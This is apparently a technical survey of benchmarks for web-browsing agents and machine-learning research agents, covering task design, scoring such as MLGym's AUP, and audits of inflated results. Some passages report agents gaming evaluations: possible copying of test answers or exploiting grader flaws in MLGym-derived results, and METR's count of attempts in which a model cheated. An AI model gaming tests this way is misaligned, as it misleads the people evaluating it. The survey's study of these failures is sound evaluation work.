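A fixed site makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference between two scores. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on WebArena Verified with four ways of reading and operating pages, and its success rate ranged from 26.4% to 67.9%. The lowest score came from a system designed for web search, which kept the text of each page but often lost its buttons and input fields. The sites were the same each time, so changes to them can't explain the gap. For tests that relied on live search results, Kim and colleagues had to run the competing systems at the same time to limit the effect of such changes.

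But replicas lack many of the obstacles an agent meets on the real web. WebArena has no advertising or robot checks, its pages don't change from week to week, and the agent never has to log in. Replicas also have fewer kinds of interface controls. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists advanced date pickers, endless scrolling and pop-up banners among the features that simulated sites often lack. And since WebArena has only one shop, an agent could do well on shopping tasks by being tuned to that shop's layout.

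### WorkArena: a real product with test data

WorkArena runs on ServiceNow's actual software. Anyone who joins the company's developer programme can get a free cloud copy, called a Personal Developer Instance, which the benchmark fills with invented data. Drouin and colleagues wrote a goal template for each of the 33 tasks, and a program fills in values such as names and product specifications.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Instances |
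|---|---|---|
| Filtering and sorting lists | 12 | 6,900 |
| Filling in forms | 5 | 5,000 |
| Ordering from a catalogue | 9 | 3,550 |
| Reading charts | 4 | 1,862 |
| Using menus | 2 | 1,600 |
| Searching a knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 |

For the knowledge base, the researchers started from a list of facts and had GPT-4 write an article containing each one, along with questions about it.

The software has awkward features that a purpose-built replica would probably leave out. For example, marking an incident as resolved makes another field compulsory. Even after basic cleaning, a page's HTML is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long. The tasks are less realistic than the software because each goal states every value the agent needs, which a colleague's request might not.

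WorkArena can clean up after each task, but users can't prevent ServiceNow from updating its software, and an update may break a task. The scripted solutions help detect this, since a script that suddenly fails suggests a change in the site rather than a weaker agent.

### Generated and altered sites

Building a replica of a website by hand takes so long that most collections have only a few. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) automates the work in two ways.

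One option is to record a real site. In one project, software stores all the traffic between browser and server during a session and plays it back later without a connection. Many requests contain a timestamp or session token that differs on each visit, so the stored response no longer matches. A program compares the recording with a second visit, works out which parts changed, and writes rules for ignoring them. This produced about 15,600 environments, each with a task. The environments look exactly like the original sites, but an agent that leaves the recorded pages may find nothing there. The researchers also kept only sessions in which an agent had completed the task offline, which probably favours easier tasks.

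The other way is to have a coding agent write new sites. For each one, Claude Code received a skill for the site to exercise (such as picking a date), one of 1,160 subjects, and one of 961 visual styles. When the researchers left out the subject and style, the sites looked much alike. The collection has about 2,800 sites, with at least ten tasks per site. The sites have no server and keep data such as a shopping basket in the browser, so resetting one takes 50 to 150 milliseconds.

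Kar and colleagues used these environments to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that works from screenshots. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of live sites, rose from 28.6% to 39.2% with the generated sites and to 35.3% with the recorded ones. The researchers derived their list of skills from attempts at Online-Mind2Web's own tasks, which could have favored that benchmark, but success on two other live benchmarks also rose by 10 and 12 points, so the improvement isn't specific to it. Part of the gain came from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned to imitate a larger model's successful episodes on real websites.

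Purpose-built sites can also be useful for diagnosis. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has ten of them, with 1,800 tasks. Each task has a reference solution and a fixed seed, so the same actions always lead to the same result. OpenApps and TimeWarp vary the appearance of their applications to test whether an agent's success depends on a particular design.

### WebVoyager and its revision

Benchmarks that use live websites don't require building a site, so the work goes into writing tasks and keeping them valid. AssistantBench avoids much of the upkeep by including only questions whose answers don't change. This excludes questions that depend on current information and tasks that end in an action instead of an answer.

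WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Coursera. A language model wrote many of the tasks, starting from those in Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded human sessions. Several companies have reported scores of 80 to 90% on WebVoyager.

In the audit behind Emergence WebVoyager, two people examined all 643 tasks. More than 75 contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Evaluators had been substituting their own dates, which affects the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach the date. Some tasks asked the agent to "book" a hotel when the task's author only wanted it to find one. About 15% asked for well-known facts, such as the 100-metre world record, that a model could probably answer from memory. Few tasks required the agent to stay on the intended site, so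 it could often use a search engine instead.

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task names its website, and a script fills in dates a set number of days ahead. Evaluators may repeat an episode only if something external, such as an outage, interrupted it. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from early 2025, completed 68.6% of these tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. Operator's success rate on the revised tasks ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

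Better wording can't be credited with the whole 18-point gap, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks and didn't say how it graded the rest. Nobody ran the same agent on the old and new wording of the same tasks, which would have isolated the effect of the wording. Most of the researchers also work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent. Still, their review of earlier results shows that the scores were already only loosely comparable. For example, the makers of one agent, Skyvern, had changed a request for a five-star recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

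### Online-Mind2Web

About two years after the original Mind2Web dataset appeared, Xue, Qi and colleagues (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025) checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They assembled a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, with a quarter of the tasks newly written, and promised to replace any tasks that expire with others of similar difficulty.

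To compare the new set's difficulty with WebVoyager's, they built a deliberately crude agent that searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 sampled from the new set. The researchers then ran six full agents, starting each on the right website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every episode. The table compares three of these agents' scores on the new set with their earlier WebVoyager scores, in per cent.

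| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | How its makers got that score | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87 | removed some tasks; grading method unknown | 61.3 |
| Browser Use | 89 | removed 55 tasks; people rechecked only episodes not graded as successes | 30.0 |
| Agent-E | 73.2 | kept all tasks; people graded them; CAPTCHAs counted as failures | 28.0 |

Browser Use appeared slightly better than Operator on WebVoyager, but it completed only half as many of the new tasks as Operator did. The crude agent's results suggest that much of the drop occurred because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. The ban on Google and the stricter grading probably contributed too.

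The later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold on Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5 came first with 42.3%, at a cost of $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in the Browser-Use scaffold for $1,577 and 36.7% in SeeAct for $246. With 300 tasks, that 3.3-point difference is within the noise. These models are all more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

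Even these benchmarks leave out part of the live web. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong protection against bots, and Emergence WebVoyager lets a person deal with CAPTCHAs. Both choices are reasonable for measuring navigation skill, but a deployed agent will run into those barriers. Websites also vary with the visitor's location. ESPN's home page shows different sports in different countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to dismiss a cookie notice first.

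### Training on the live web

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest open attempt to train agents on real websites. It combines ten existing task sets. GPT-4o wrote a list of criteria for each task and created easier versions of complex tasks by keeping only some of their criteria. The resulting set has 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites, but 20 of those sites account for about half of the tasks, which limits the variety.

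The researchers set aside 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website, and removed every training task that used one of those sites. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on the test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 test tasks, using a prompt written for Qwen. Qwen's improvement is good evidence that practice on some sites helps on others. However, GPT-4o graded both the training and the test episodes, so Qwen may partly have learned what this grader accepts.

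Some sites block agents during live training, so WebGym keeps a running list of sites to avoid. WebGym's ten sources include Online-Mind2Web, AgentSynth and other benchmarks, so anyone who trains a model on WebGym should check for overlap before testing the model on one of those benchmarks.

### Which sites suit which question

| Question | Suitable sites | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent operate a particular control? | small synthetic pages | success doesn't carry over to long tasks |
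| Did a change to the model or scaffold help? | self-hosted replicas | the improvement may be specific to a few sites |
| Does the agent take harmful or irreversible actions? | self-hosted replicas | reset after every episode that changes data |
| Can the agent work in a particular business product? | a test copy of that product | updates can break tasks |
| Does success depend on a site's design? | altered sites | the underlying applications are simple |
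| How can a model get enough practice? | generated or recorded sites | test it on live sites it hasn't seen |
| How often would the agent succeed for users now? | live sites | run all agents in the same period and country, and list every task removed |

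## MLGym: an environment for machine-learning research tasks

MLGym is a framework for running machine-learning research tasks, and MLGym-Bench is the set of 13 tasks released with it. The agent usually starts with a working but mediocre program and tries to raise its score. Most web tasks are either completed or not, but a machine-learning program can nearly always be improved a little, so MLGym grades the quality of the agent's result.

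### The four parts

MLGym separates the agent, the environment, the datasets and the tasks, so a user can replace one without rewriting the others.

The agent is a language model in a scaffold. The default scaffold is adapted from SWE-agent, which other researchers built for software engineering. At each step the model writes a short discussion and exactly one shell command. The scaffold keeps only the five most recent commands and their outputs in the prompt.

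The environment wraps a Docker container in the Gymnasium interface and supplies tools as scripts that the agent calls like any other command. They include file search, a viewer that shows 1,000 lines at a time, an editor that rejects Python changes with syntax errors, and the two grading commands, `validate` and `submit`. Other tools search the research literature, read PDFs and keep notes. An agent can use its notes to recover a good configuration after that configuration has dropped out of the five-step window. Nathani and colleagues describe episodes in which this helped, but they left the literature and note-taking tools out of their main experiment, so its scores don't measure how much those tools help.

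A dataset is a short configuration file that points to local files or to Hugging Face, a public repository of datasets and models. Several tasks can share one dataset. The environment puts read-only copies of local files in the agent's workspace. For a Hugging Face dataset, the agent receives the address and must load the data itself.

A task is another configuration file. The template in Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, who generated hundreds of new tasks for MLGym, shows what it contains. Filled in for a task about a logic solver, with invented file names, it might read:

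```
id: three_sat_heuristic
description: Write a faster rule for choosing variables.
dataset_configs: []
task_entrypoint: PythonSubmissionTasks
training_timeout: 1800
starter_code: [solver.py, target.py]
baseline_paths: [target.py]
evaluation_paths: [evaluate.py]
evaluation_read_only: true
```

The `task_entrypoint` line sets the form of the submission. An agent can submit a file of predictions, a trained model with its configuration, a language model that the grader runs on several GPUs, or Python code that the grader executes. MLE-bench accepts only a file of predictions, which would not work for a game-playing strategy because the grader has to run the strategy against an opponent.

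The agent can read the evaluation script to learn the required format, but if it tries to edit the script, the editor refuses with a message. Anyone adding a task should check that `evaluation_read_only` is set to true, which prevents this tampering. The agent could still copy the correct test answers into its submission if they are in a file it can read or a public dataset it can download.

### One episode

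At the start of an episode, the environment launches the container, installs the Python packages the task needs, and copies the data and starter code into a workspace. The agent works there without administrator rights. The table shows a hypothetical episode on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The file names and most of the scores are invented.

| Step | Command | What the agent gets back |
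|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` | a list of files |
| 2 | `open baseline.py` | the starter code |
| 3 | `python baseline.py` | a training log, after 15 minutes |
| 4 | `validate` | accuracy 0.497 |
| 5 | `edit 40:62`, with a much larger network | the changed lines |
| 6 | `python baseline.py` | an interruption after 30 minutes |
| 7 | `edit 12:12`, with fewer passes over the data | the changed line |
| 8 | `python baseline.py` | a training log and new predictions |
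| 9 | `validate` | accuracy 0.840 |
| 10 | `submit` | the final score, and the episode ends |

The 30-minute limit on training stops agents from improving their scores just by training larger models. An episode can last 50 steps, and if the agent hasn't submitted by then, MLGym grades whatever is in the workspace. This agent stopped with 40 steps left, which is a common way to lose points. Some models in the original experiment submitted as early as step 5.

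Research episodes take longer than web episodes. In the original experiment, a CIFAR-10 episode took about four hours on one GPU, and a language-modelling episode about four hours on two GPUs. The game tasks took half an hour and needed no GPU.

### The 13 tasks

The table lists each task with the starter code's score and the best final-submission score from any of the five models that Nathani and colleagues tested.

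| Domain | Task | Measure | Starter code | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | predict house prices | R², share of variation explained | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| Vision | classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | accuracy | 0.497 | 0.894 |
| Vision | classify clothing (Fashion MNIST) | accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 |
| Vision | write image captions (MS-COCO) | BLEU, overlap with human captions | 0.279 | 0.294 |
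| Language | judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 |
| Language | train a small language model | loss, lower is better | 4.673 | 3.966 |
| Reinforcement learning | find the way through a maze | average return | 15.7 | 48.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | drive an underpowered car up a hill | average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | play Breakout | average score | 48.8 | 71.4 |
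| Logic | speed up a 3-SAT solver | seconds, lower is better | 16.16 | 13.68 |
| Game theory | Prisoner's Dilemma | average reward | 2.372 | 2.630 |
| Game theory | Battle of the Sexes | average reward | 1.023 | 1.443 |
| Game theory | Colonel Blotto | average reward | −0.248 | 0.247 |

Some of the starting points are very weak. The MNLI task uses BERT, a 2018 language model that reaches about 84% accuracy on this dataset with standard settings. The best agent raised accuracy by 31 points, which brought it only to roughly that level.

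The game tasks are also easier than they sound, because the agent writes a strategy to play against a fixed opponent whose code it can read. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that this setup tests whether an agent can understand and exploit a program. They planned later tasks with hidden opponents.

The 3-SAT task is the easiest to follow in full. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts joined by "or". For example:

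(a or b or c) and (a or not b or d) and (a or not c or not d)

The solver picks a variable, tries a value, simplifies the formula, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. The starter code picks variables at random. If it picks b and tries "true", two clauses remain. If it picks a and tries "true", all three clauses are satisfied at once. An agent might therefore write a rule that picks the most frequent variable, with each variable stored as a number and a minus sign for "not":

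```
def choose(clauses):
    counts = Counter(abs(x) for clause in clauses for x in clause)
    return counts.most_common(1)[0][0]
```

The agent can change only this rule, not the rest of the solver. The score is the total time for 100 generated problems, including the time the rule takes to run, so a clever rule can score worse than one that runs faster. The best submission cut the time by about 15%. Times also depend on the machine. In Cai and Behl's later runs, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, averaged 11.62 seconds, faster than any of the original five models. Different hardware could easily explain that, so anyone running this task should time the starter code again on their own machine.

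### Combining the scores

Suppose two invented agents attempt three tasks.

| Task | Starter code | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Solver time in seconds (lower is better) | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Maze return | 15 | 10 | 30 |

The average raw score is 8.6 for A and 14.2 for B. Writing accuracy as a percentage changes the averages to 38.3 and 34.0, which puts A ahead although neither agent has changed. A slower solver also raises the average, so it counts as an improvement. Averaging ranks avoids both problems but loses the size of the differences.

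Nathani and colleagues instead use performance profiles, a method from research on optimization software. For each task t and agent m, they compute a ratio r between the agent's score ℓ and the best score of any agent:

r(t, m) = ℓ(t, m) / (lowest score on t), if lower is better

r(t, m) = (highest score on t) / ℓ(t, m), if higher is better

The best agent on a task has a ratio of 1, and everyone else has a larger one. An agent that fails to beat the starter code, or never produces a valid result, receives 1.05 times the starter code's ratio. The performance profile ρ is the share of the |T| tasks on which the agent comes within a given distance τ of the best:

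ρₘ(τ) = (number of tasks with log₁₀ r(t, m) ≤ τ) / |T|

The AUP is the area under this curve:

AUPₘ = ∫ ρₘ(τ) dτ, from 0 to τmax

Here τmax is the smallest distance at which every agent's profile has reached 1. The paper prints the integral's lower limit as 1, which would exclude every difference smaller than a factor of ten. This is probably a mistake, because the published scores can be reproduced only by integrating from 0 to about 1.2.

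For the invented agents, the ratios work out as follows.

| Task | A: ratio | A: log₁₀ | B: ratio | B: log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 | 0.176 |
| Solver time | 15/12 = 1.25 | 0.097 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze return | 1.05 × 30/15 = 2.1 | 0.322 | 1 | 0 |

A's profile starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 at τ = 0.097, and reaches 1 at τ = 0.322, which is also τmax. B's profile starts at 2/3 and reaches 1 at τ = 0.176.

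AUP of A = 1/3 × 0.097 + 2/3 × (0.322 − 0.097) = 0.18

AUP of B = 2/3 × 0.176 + 1 × (0.322 − 0.176) = 0.26

B wins, and would still win if accuracy were written as a percentage. The penalty for failure is surprisingly mild. A's actual maze ratio is 30/10 = 3, but the rule replaces it with 2.1, so finishing far below the starter code is penalized no more than finishing just below it.

The AUP simplifies to τmax minus the average of log₁₀ r, because each task contributes τmax − log₁₀ r to the area. An agent's AUP depends on which other agents are in the comparison, because they set the best score on each task. A percentage gain in AUP has no fixed meaning, since adding one very bad agent can raise τmax and everyone's AUP with it. The ratios also don't work when scores can be negative. Colonel Blotto's starter code scores −0.248, so the penalty for failing that task would have no logarithm.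 This problem didn't arise in the original experiment because all five models beat that starter code.

*MLE-Dojo* adopts the AUP but bases the penalty for failed runs on the lowest valid score of any model, so its AUP scores are not comparable with MLGym's.

### The original experiment

Nathani and colleagues published their experiment in February 2025, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. They ran five models in the default scaffold, four times per task. Across the four runs, "best attempt" is the highest score that `validate` or `submit` returned, and "best submission" is the highest final score. The costs in the table are calculated from the paper's average token counts and listed prices.

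| Model | AUP, best attempt | AUP, best submission | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.150 | 1.176 | $9.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 1.135 | $2.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 1.125 | $0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.015 | 1.039 | $1.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.029 | $0.69 |

With τmax at about 1.2, o1-preview's best-attempt scores were typically within a factor of 1.12 of the best, compared with 1.14 for Claude and 1.58 for GPT-4o. The order of the top three is uncertain because the paper gives no error bars and each score is the best of four runs. Gemini was clearly the best value, costing about 25 times less than o1-preview by these figures, although the paper's text gives a factor of nine.

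The AUP of o1-preview is higher for its submissions than for its best attempts, even though none of its submissions beat its own best attempt. The reason is the Colonel Blotto task, where Claude's best attempt scored 0.576 to o1-preview's 0.248, but Claude's best submission scored only 0.228. This lowered the standard on that task, so o1-preview went from well behind to first without improving.

An agent that tries many changes has to remember which one worked and go back to it. Claude also failed to do this on image captions. Its best attempt scored 0.298, slightly above the starter code's 0.279, but its best submission scored 0.125.

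About three quarters of the errors that ended episodes were evaluation errors, usually because the submission was missing or in the wrong format. A low score in MLGym can therefore reflect poor file handling more than poor research. Half of the agents' actions were edits, and 1% were searches.

Nathani and colleagues conclude that the models usually improved the starter code by finding better hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are normally chosen before training. They saw no new algorithms or architectures and no substantial improvements. They don't classify the individual changes, so it is hard to tell how often a model tried something more ambitious and failed. The setup may also have encouraged tuning, since changing a few settings is often the most sensible approach with weak starter code, 50 steps, and 30 minutes per training run.

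### Choosing the best attempt on the test set

The agent can call `validate`, which returns the score on the test set, as often as its 50 steps allow. This breaks a basic rule of machine learning, which is to choose between models on one set of data and report the result on another.

To see why the rule exists, suppose an agent trains ten models that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 85%. Each measured score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The agent keeps the model with the highest score. For n independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the largest is

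σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all x. For ten attempts this comes to 1.54σ. The agent will report about 86.5% on average, although it has found nothing better than its first model.

| Equally good attempts | Expected gain by chance, with one point of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
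| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The effect is probably smaller on MLGym's larger test sets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 85% accuracy the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000), or 0.36 points, and the best of ten attempts would gain about 0.55 points by chance. Similar models also tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the gain further. Chance selection can't explain a rise from 50% to 89%, but it could easily decide the order of Gemini and o1-preview on MNLI, where they scored 83.8% and 83.6%. It matters more on tasks with noisier scores, such as the reinforcement-learning ones. Reporting the best of four runs adds a second round of selection.

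Nathani and colleagues included the `validate` command so that agents could keep improving their test scores during an episode. It also lets the researchers record the best attempt, which they treat as an estimate of what a model could achieve if it always submitted its best work. Feedback helps agents experiment, but it doesn't have to come from the test set. A user could have `validate` grade on one set of data and keep a second set outside the container to grade the final submission once. The agent would still get feedback, and the reported score would be free of this bias.

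### Training agents with MLGym

Nathani and colleagues designed MLGym partly for reinforcement learning, but its main later use has been to train models by imitation. Cai and Behl had GPT-5 propose machine-learning topics, match them to real datasets, and write the configuration, starter code and evaluation script for each task. A GPT-5 agent then tried each task in MLGym. If an error occurred, GPT-5 usually got to repair the files, and the pipeline discarded tasks that still failed after several rounds. GPT-5 then attempted the remaining tasks many times, and Cai and Behl trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the successful attempts.

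The revised version of the paper, renamed *ML-AutoResearch*, has 555 tasks and about 17,000 training episodes. Training raised the average AUP on MLGym-Bench over three evaluation runs by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion one, and 5.9% for the 14-billion one. The 8-billion model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 of 39 afterwards, so much of what it learned was apparently how to finish a task at all. Some of this carried over to MLAgentBench, an older benchmark with different code and graders, where the same model's average score rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

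Some of the individual scores are hard to believe. Several trained models reached exactly 100% on CIFAR-10 or Fashion MNIST, which even the best image classifiers don't manage. The 14-billion-parameter model's average caption score was 0.760 with a standard deviation of 0.416, which fits three runs that scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.28. A score of 1.0 would mean its captions matched the human ones word for word. The paper doesn't explain these results. The agents may have found the test answers or a flaw in the grading, and either would inflate the AUP gains.

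Cai and Behl name reinforcement learning as the next step, but point out that one episode can include hours of GPU training and that rewards on different tasks have very different scales. Published work on reinforcement learning for such agents has mostly used other environments. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench. The trained model outperformed much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 8 of them. The researchers had picked tasks on which the model could already produce a valid solution before this training, because otherwise it would have had no reward to learn from.

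MLGym's default scaffold requires the model to write down its reasoning before each command. *ML-Agent* (2025) tested the same requirement. Agents trained with it improved more than agents trained without it on all 12 tasks, including nine that neither group had seen in training.

### Six levels of research ability

Nathani and colleagues also propose a scale for how much an agent can contribute to AI research.

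| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0: Reproduction | repeat the results of an existing paper, with or without its code |
| 1: Baseline improvement | improve given code that is not the best known |
| 2: State of the art | match the best known result from a task description and earlier literature, without seeing the paper or code behind it |
| 3: Novel contribution | invent a method that sets new records on several benchmarks and merits publication at a top conference |
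| 4: Groundbreaking contribution | identify important questions itself and produce work worthy of a conference's best-paper award |
| 5: Long-term agenda | pursue its own research programme for weeks to years, with discoveries worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize |

MLGym-Bench targets level 1. Even the best possible score wouldn't show that an agent had reached level 2, because the agent starts from working code and a good result may already be widely known. For example, the language-modelling task starts from version 8 of a public project whose later versions are faster, and a newer model may have been trained on them. Nathani and colleagues suggest that a model able to solve much of MLGym-Bench could probably carry out many open-ended AI research tasks. That seems too strong, because tuning settings can improve scores considerably and the tasks have no score at which they count as solved.

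An evaluation script can check levels 1 and 2, since both are measured by a number. Levels 3 to 5 depend on whether researchers would find the work new and important. *ResearchGym* (2026) moves toward these higher levels by having agents propose new hypotheses and try to beat strong human results.

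## Choosing research tasks for an agent

MLGym's tasks start from weak code, so an agent can raise its score a lot without discovering anything. Other benchmarks give the agent a stronger starting point or a less definite goal. Most of them take work that people have already done and hide part of it.

MLE-bench and MLE-Dojo use competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. RE-Bench consists of engineering problems that human experts also attempted. In PaperBench, the agent replicates a published paper. In ResearchGym, the agent gets a paper's code without the paper's main idea. *MLR-Bench* (2025) gives the agent only a topic.

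| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What is hidden | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, MLE-Dojo | a competition's instructions and training data | the test answers | the competition's metric, compared with human entries |
| RE-Bench | working code to improve | a strong reference solution | a measured result, compared with experts under time limits |
| PaperBench | a published paper | the authors' code | a detailed rubric |
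| ResearchGym | a paper's data, older methods and evaluation scripts | the paper's own method | the paper's own metrics |
| MLR-Bench | a workshop topic | nothing, since there is no known answer | ratings by language models |

### Competitions and timed engineering problems

A Kaggle competition comes with data, a metric and a leaderboard of human entries, so it is easy to turn into a task. MLE-bench includes 75 such competitions. But the organisers have already decided what to predict and how to measure success, so the agent does only the later part of a research project. Many good solutions are also public, and a model may have been trained on them.

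Some data-science tasks come with files to analyse but can be solved from the prompt alone. Suppose a task asks whether the smokers in a file of insurance records pay more. A model can guess "yes" without opening the file, and the grader will accept the answer. *DSGym* (2026), a framework for data-analysis agents, audited widely used benchmarks and filtered out tasks with such shortcuts. An easy check for any data-analysis benchmark is to remove the files and see which tasks the agent still solves.

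RE-Bench has only seven problems, but it also includes data on how well human experts do on them in a given time. The starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1, though higher scores are possible. In late 2024, when Wijk and colleagues published the benchmark, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts if both had two hours per problem. The agents worked faster, but the experts gained more from extra time. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents when both had a total of 32 hours over several attempts.

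Those agents are now two years old. METR, the non-profit behind RE-Bench, later included the benchmark in its original task suite for estimating time horizons (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Using a later version of the suite, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers neither estimate robust, and both are time horizons rather than RE-Bench scores.

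Agents have also beaten human experts on similar work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including one in which agents optimised the training of a small language model. METR has since added longer, more open-ended tasks to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models do less well where the work requires judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

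### Replicating a paper

In PaperBench, the agent reads a paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and writes code to reproduce its results from scratch. No single metric covers the whole task, so the benchmark's builders developed rubrics with the papers' authors. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements, and a language model checks the agent's work against them, so an agent that implements the method correctly but never finishes the experiments gets partial credit.

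Implementing a method from a paper tests whether an agent can understand the method and make it work. The agent doesn't have to come up with the method, because the paper describes it. Agents get less information in FIRE-Bench, where they have to recover a known finding without seeing the original code or conclusions, according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026).

### ResearchGym: a paper without its method

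ResearchGym began with 1,387 papers that had won special recognition at 2025 conferences. GPT-5 extracted facts about each paper, such as whether its code was public and how much GPU memory its experiments needed. Filtering on these facts left 90 papers. From those, ResearchGym selected five that covered different subjects, had objective measures and left room for new ideas.

The builders removed each paper's new method from its repository but kept the datasets, evaluation scripts, software versions and older methods used as baselines. To test the result, they put the new method back and ran it, and its scores came close to the published ones.

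The agent also gets a description of the goal and a results table with blanks to fill in. One task is to find a better way to split materials-science text into tokens. Its table covers 12 sub-tasks, such as identifying named entities and classifying the relations between them. The five papers have 39 sub-tasks in total, which mostly test the same method on different data or in different settings. Each paper has one main sub-task.

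A GPT-5 agent attempted each paper three times, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for model calls per run. It could search the web for material from before October 2024, but the researchers blocked 160 addresses related to the papers. The table gives scores on the main sub-tasks as a fraction of each paper's original result. The baseline column is calculated the same way from the published scores.

| Subject of the paper | Best supplied baseline | Agent's best run | Average of three runs |
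|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Matching images with text | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline. The 0.94 in the first row is close to the best human result but below the 0.99 scored by a method already in the repository. A score given as a fraction of the best human result means little unless the starting score is reported with it.

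The typical run was much worse than the best one. Three of the 15 runs produced no valid result on the main sub-task and counted as zero, including two of the three runs on the materials task. Valid runs also varied widely. All three runs on the first task were valid but averaged 0.40, against a best of 0.94. The agent completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average.

Even the one success is less clear than it looks. *ResearchGym* describes it as surpassing the original authors' solution. On one of the task's two measures, the agent scored 0.589 and the authors 0.463. On the other, the agent scored 0.525, below both the authors' 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The overall score is the average of the two ratios:

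(0.589/0.463 + 0.525/0.602) / 2 = (1.27 + 0.87) / 2 = 1.07

The agent found a method that did much better on one measure and worse on the other. Whether that counts as progress depends on which measure matters more to the user.

The researchers gave the agent a short description of the hidden method to test whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. With this hint, its average score rose from its usual 0.39 to 0.53, still well below the baselines. On the reinforcement-learning task, it correctly planned a model that would generate artificial experience to learn from, but the model never generated any, and the agent scored 0.02. These results suggest that execution was the bigger obstacle, but the evidence is thin because the hinted scores appear to come from single runs.

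The agent's ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on the first task in the table, it kept combining the same two kinds of technique under different names. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, since the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Two other agents had 24 hours and $20 from the start. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. Current models would probably score higher than any of these agents, but the five papers have been public for more than a year, so part of the improvement could come from training on them.

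### Scoring novelty as well as performance

ResearchGym rewards any method that raises the score, including a small variation on an old one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, try to measure originality separately. They chose 18 tasks, drawn from past competitions and classic optimization problems, and collected known solutions to each. A valid solution s gets two scores:

G(s) = V(s) − the highest V of any known solution

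N(s) = the smallest D(s, h) for any known solution h

G is the performance gain and N is the novelty. V measures how well a solution performs, and D measures how much two solutions differ. An invalid solution gets no credit for novelty.

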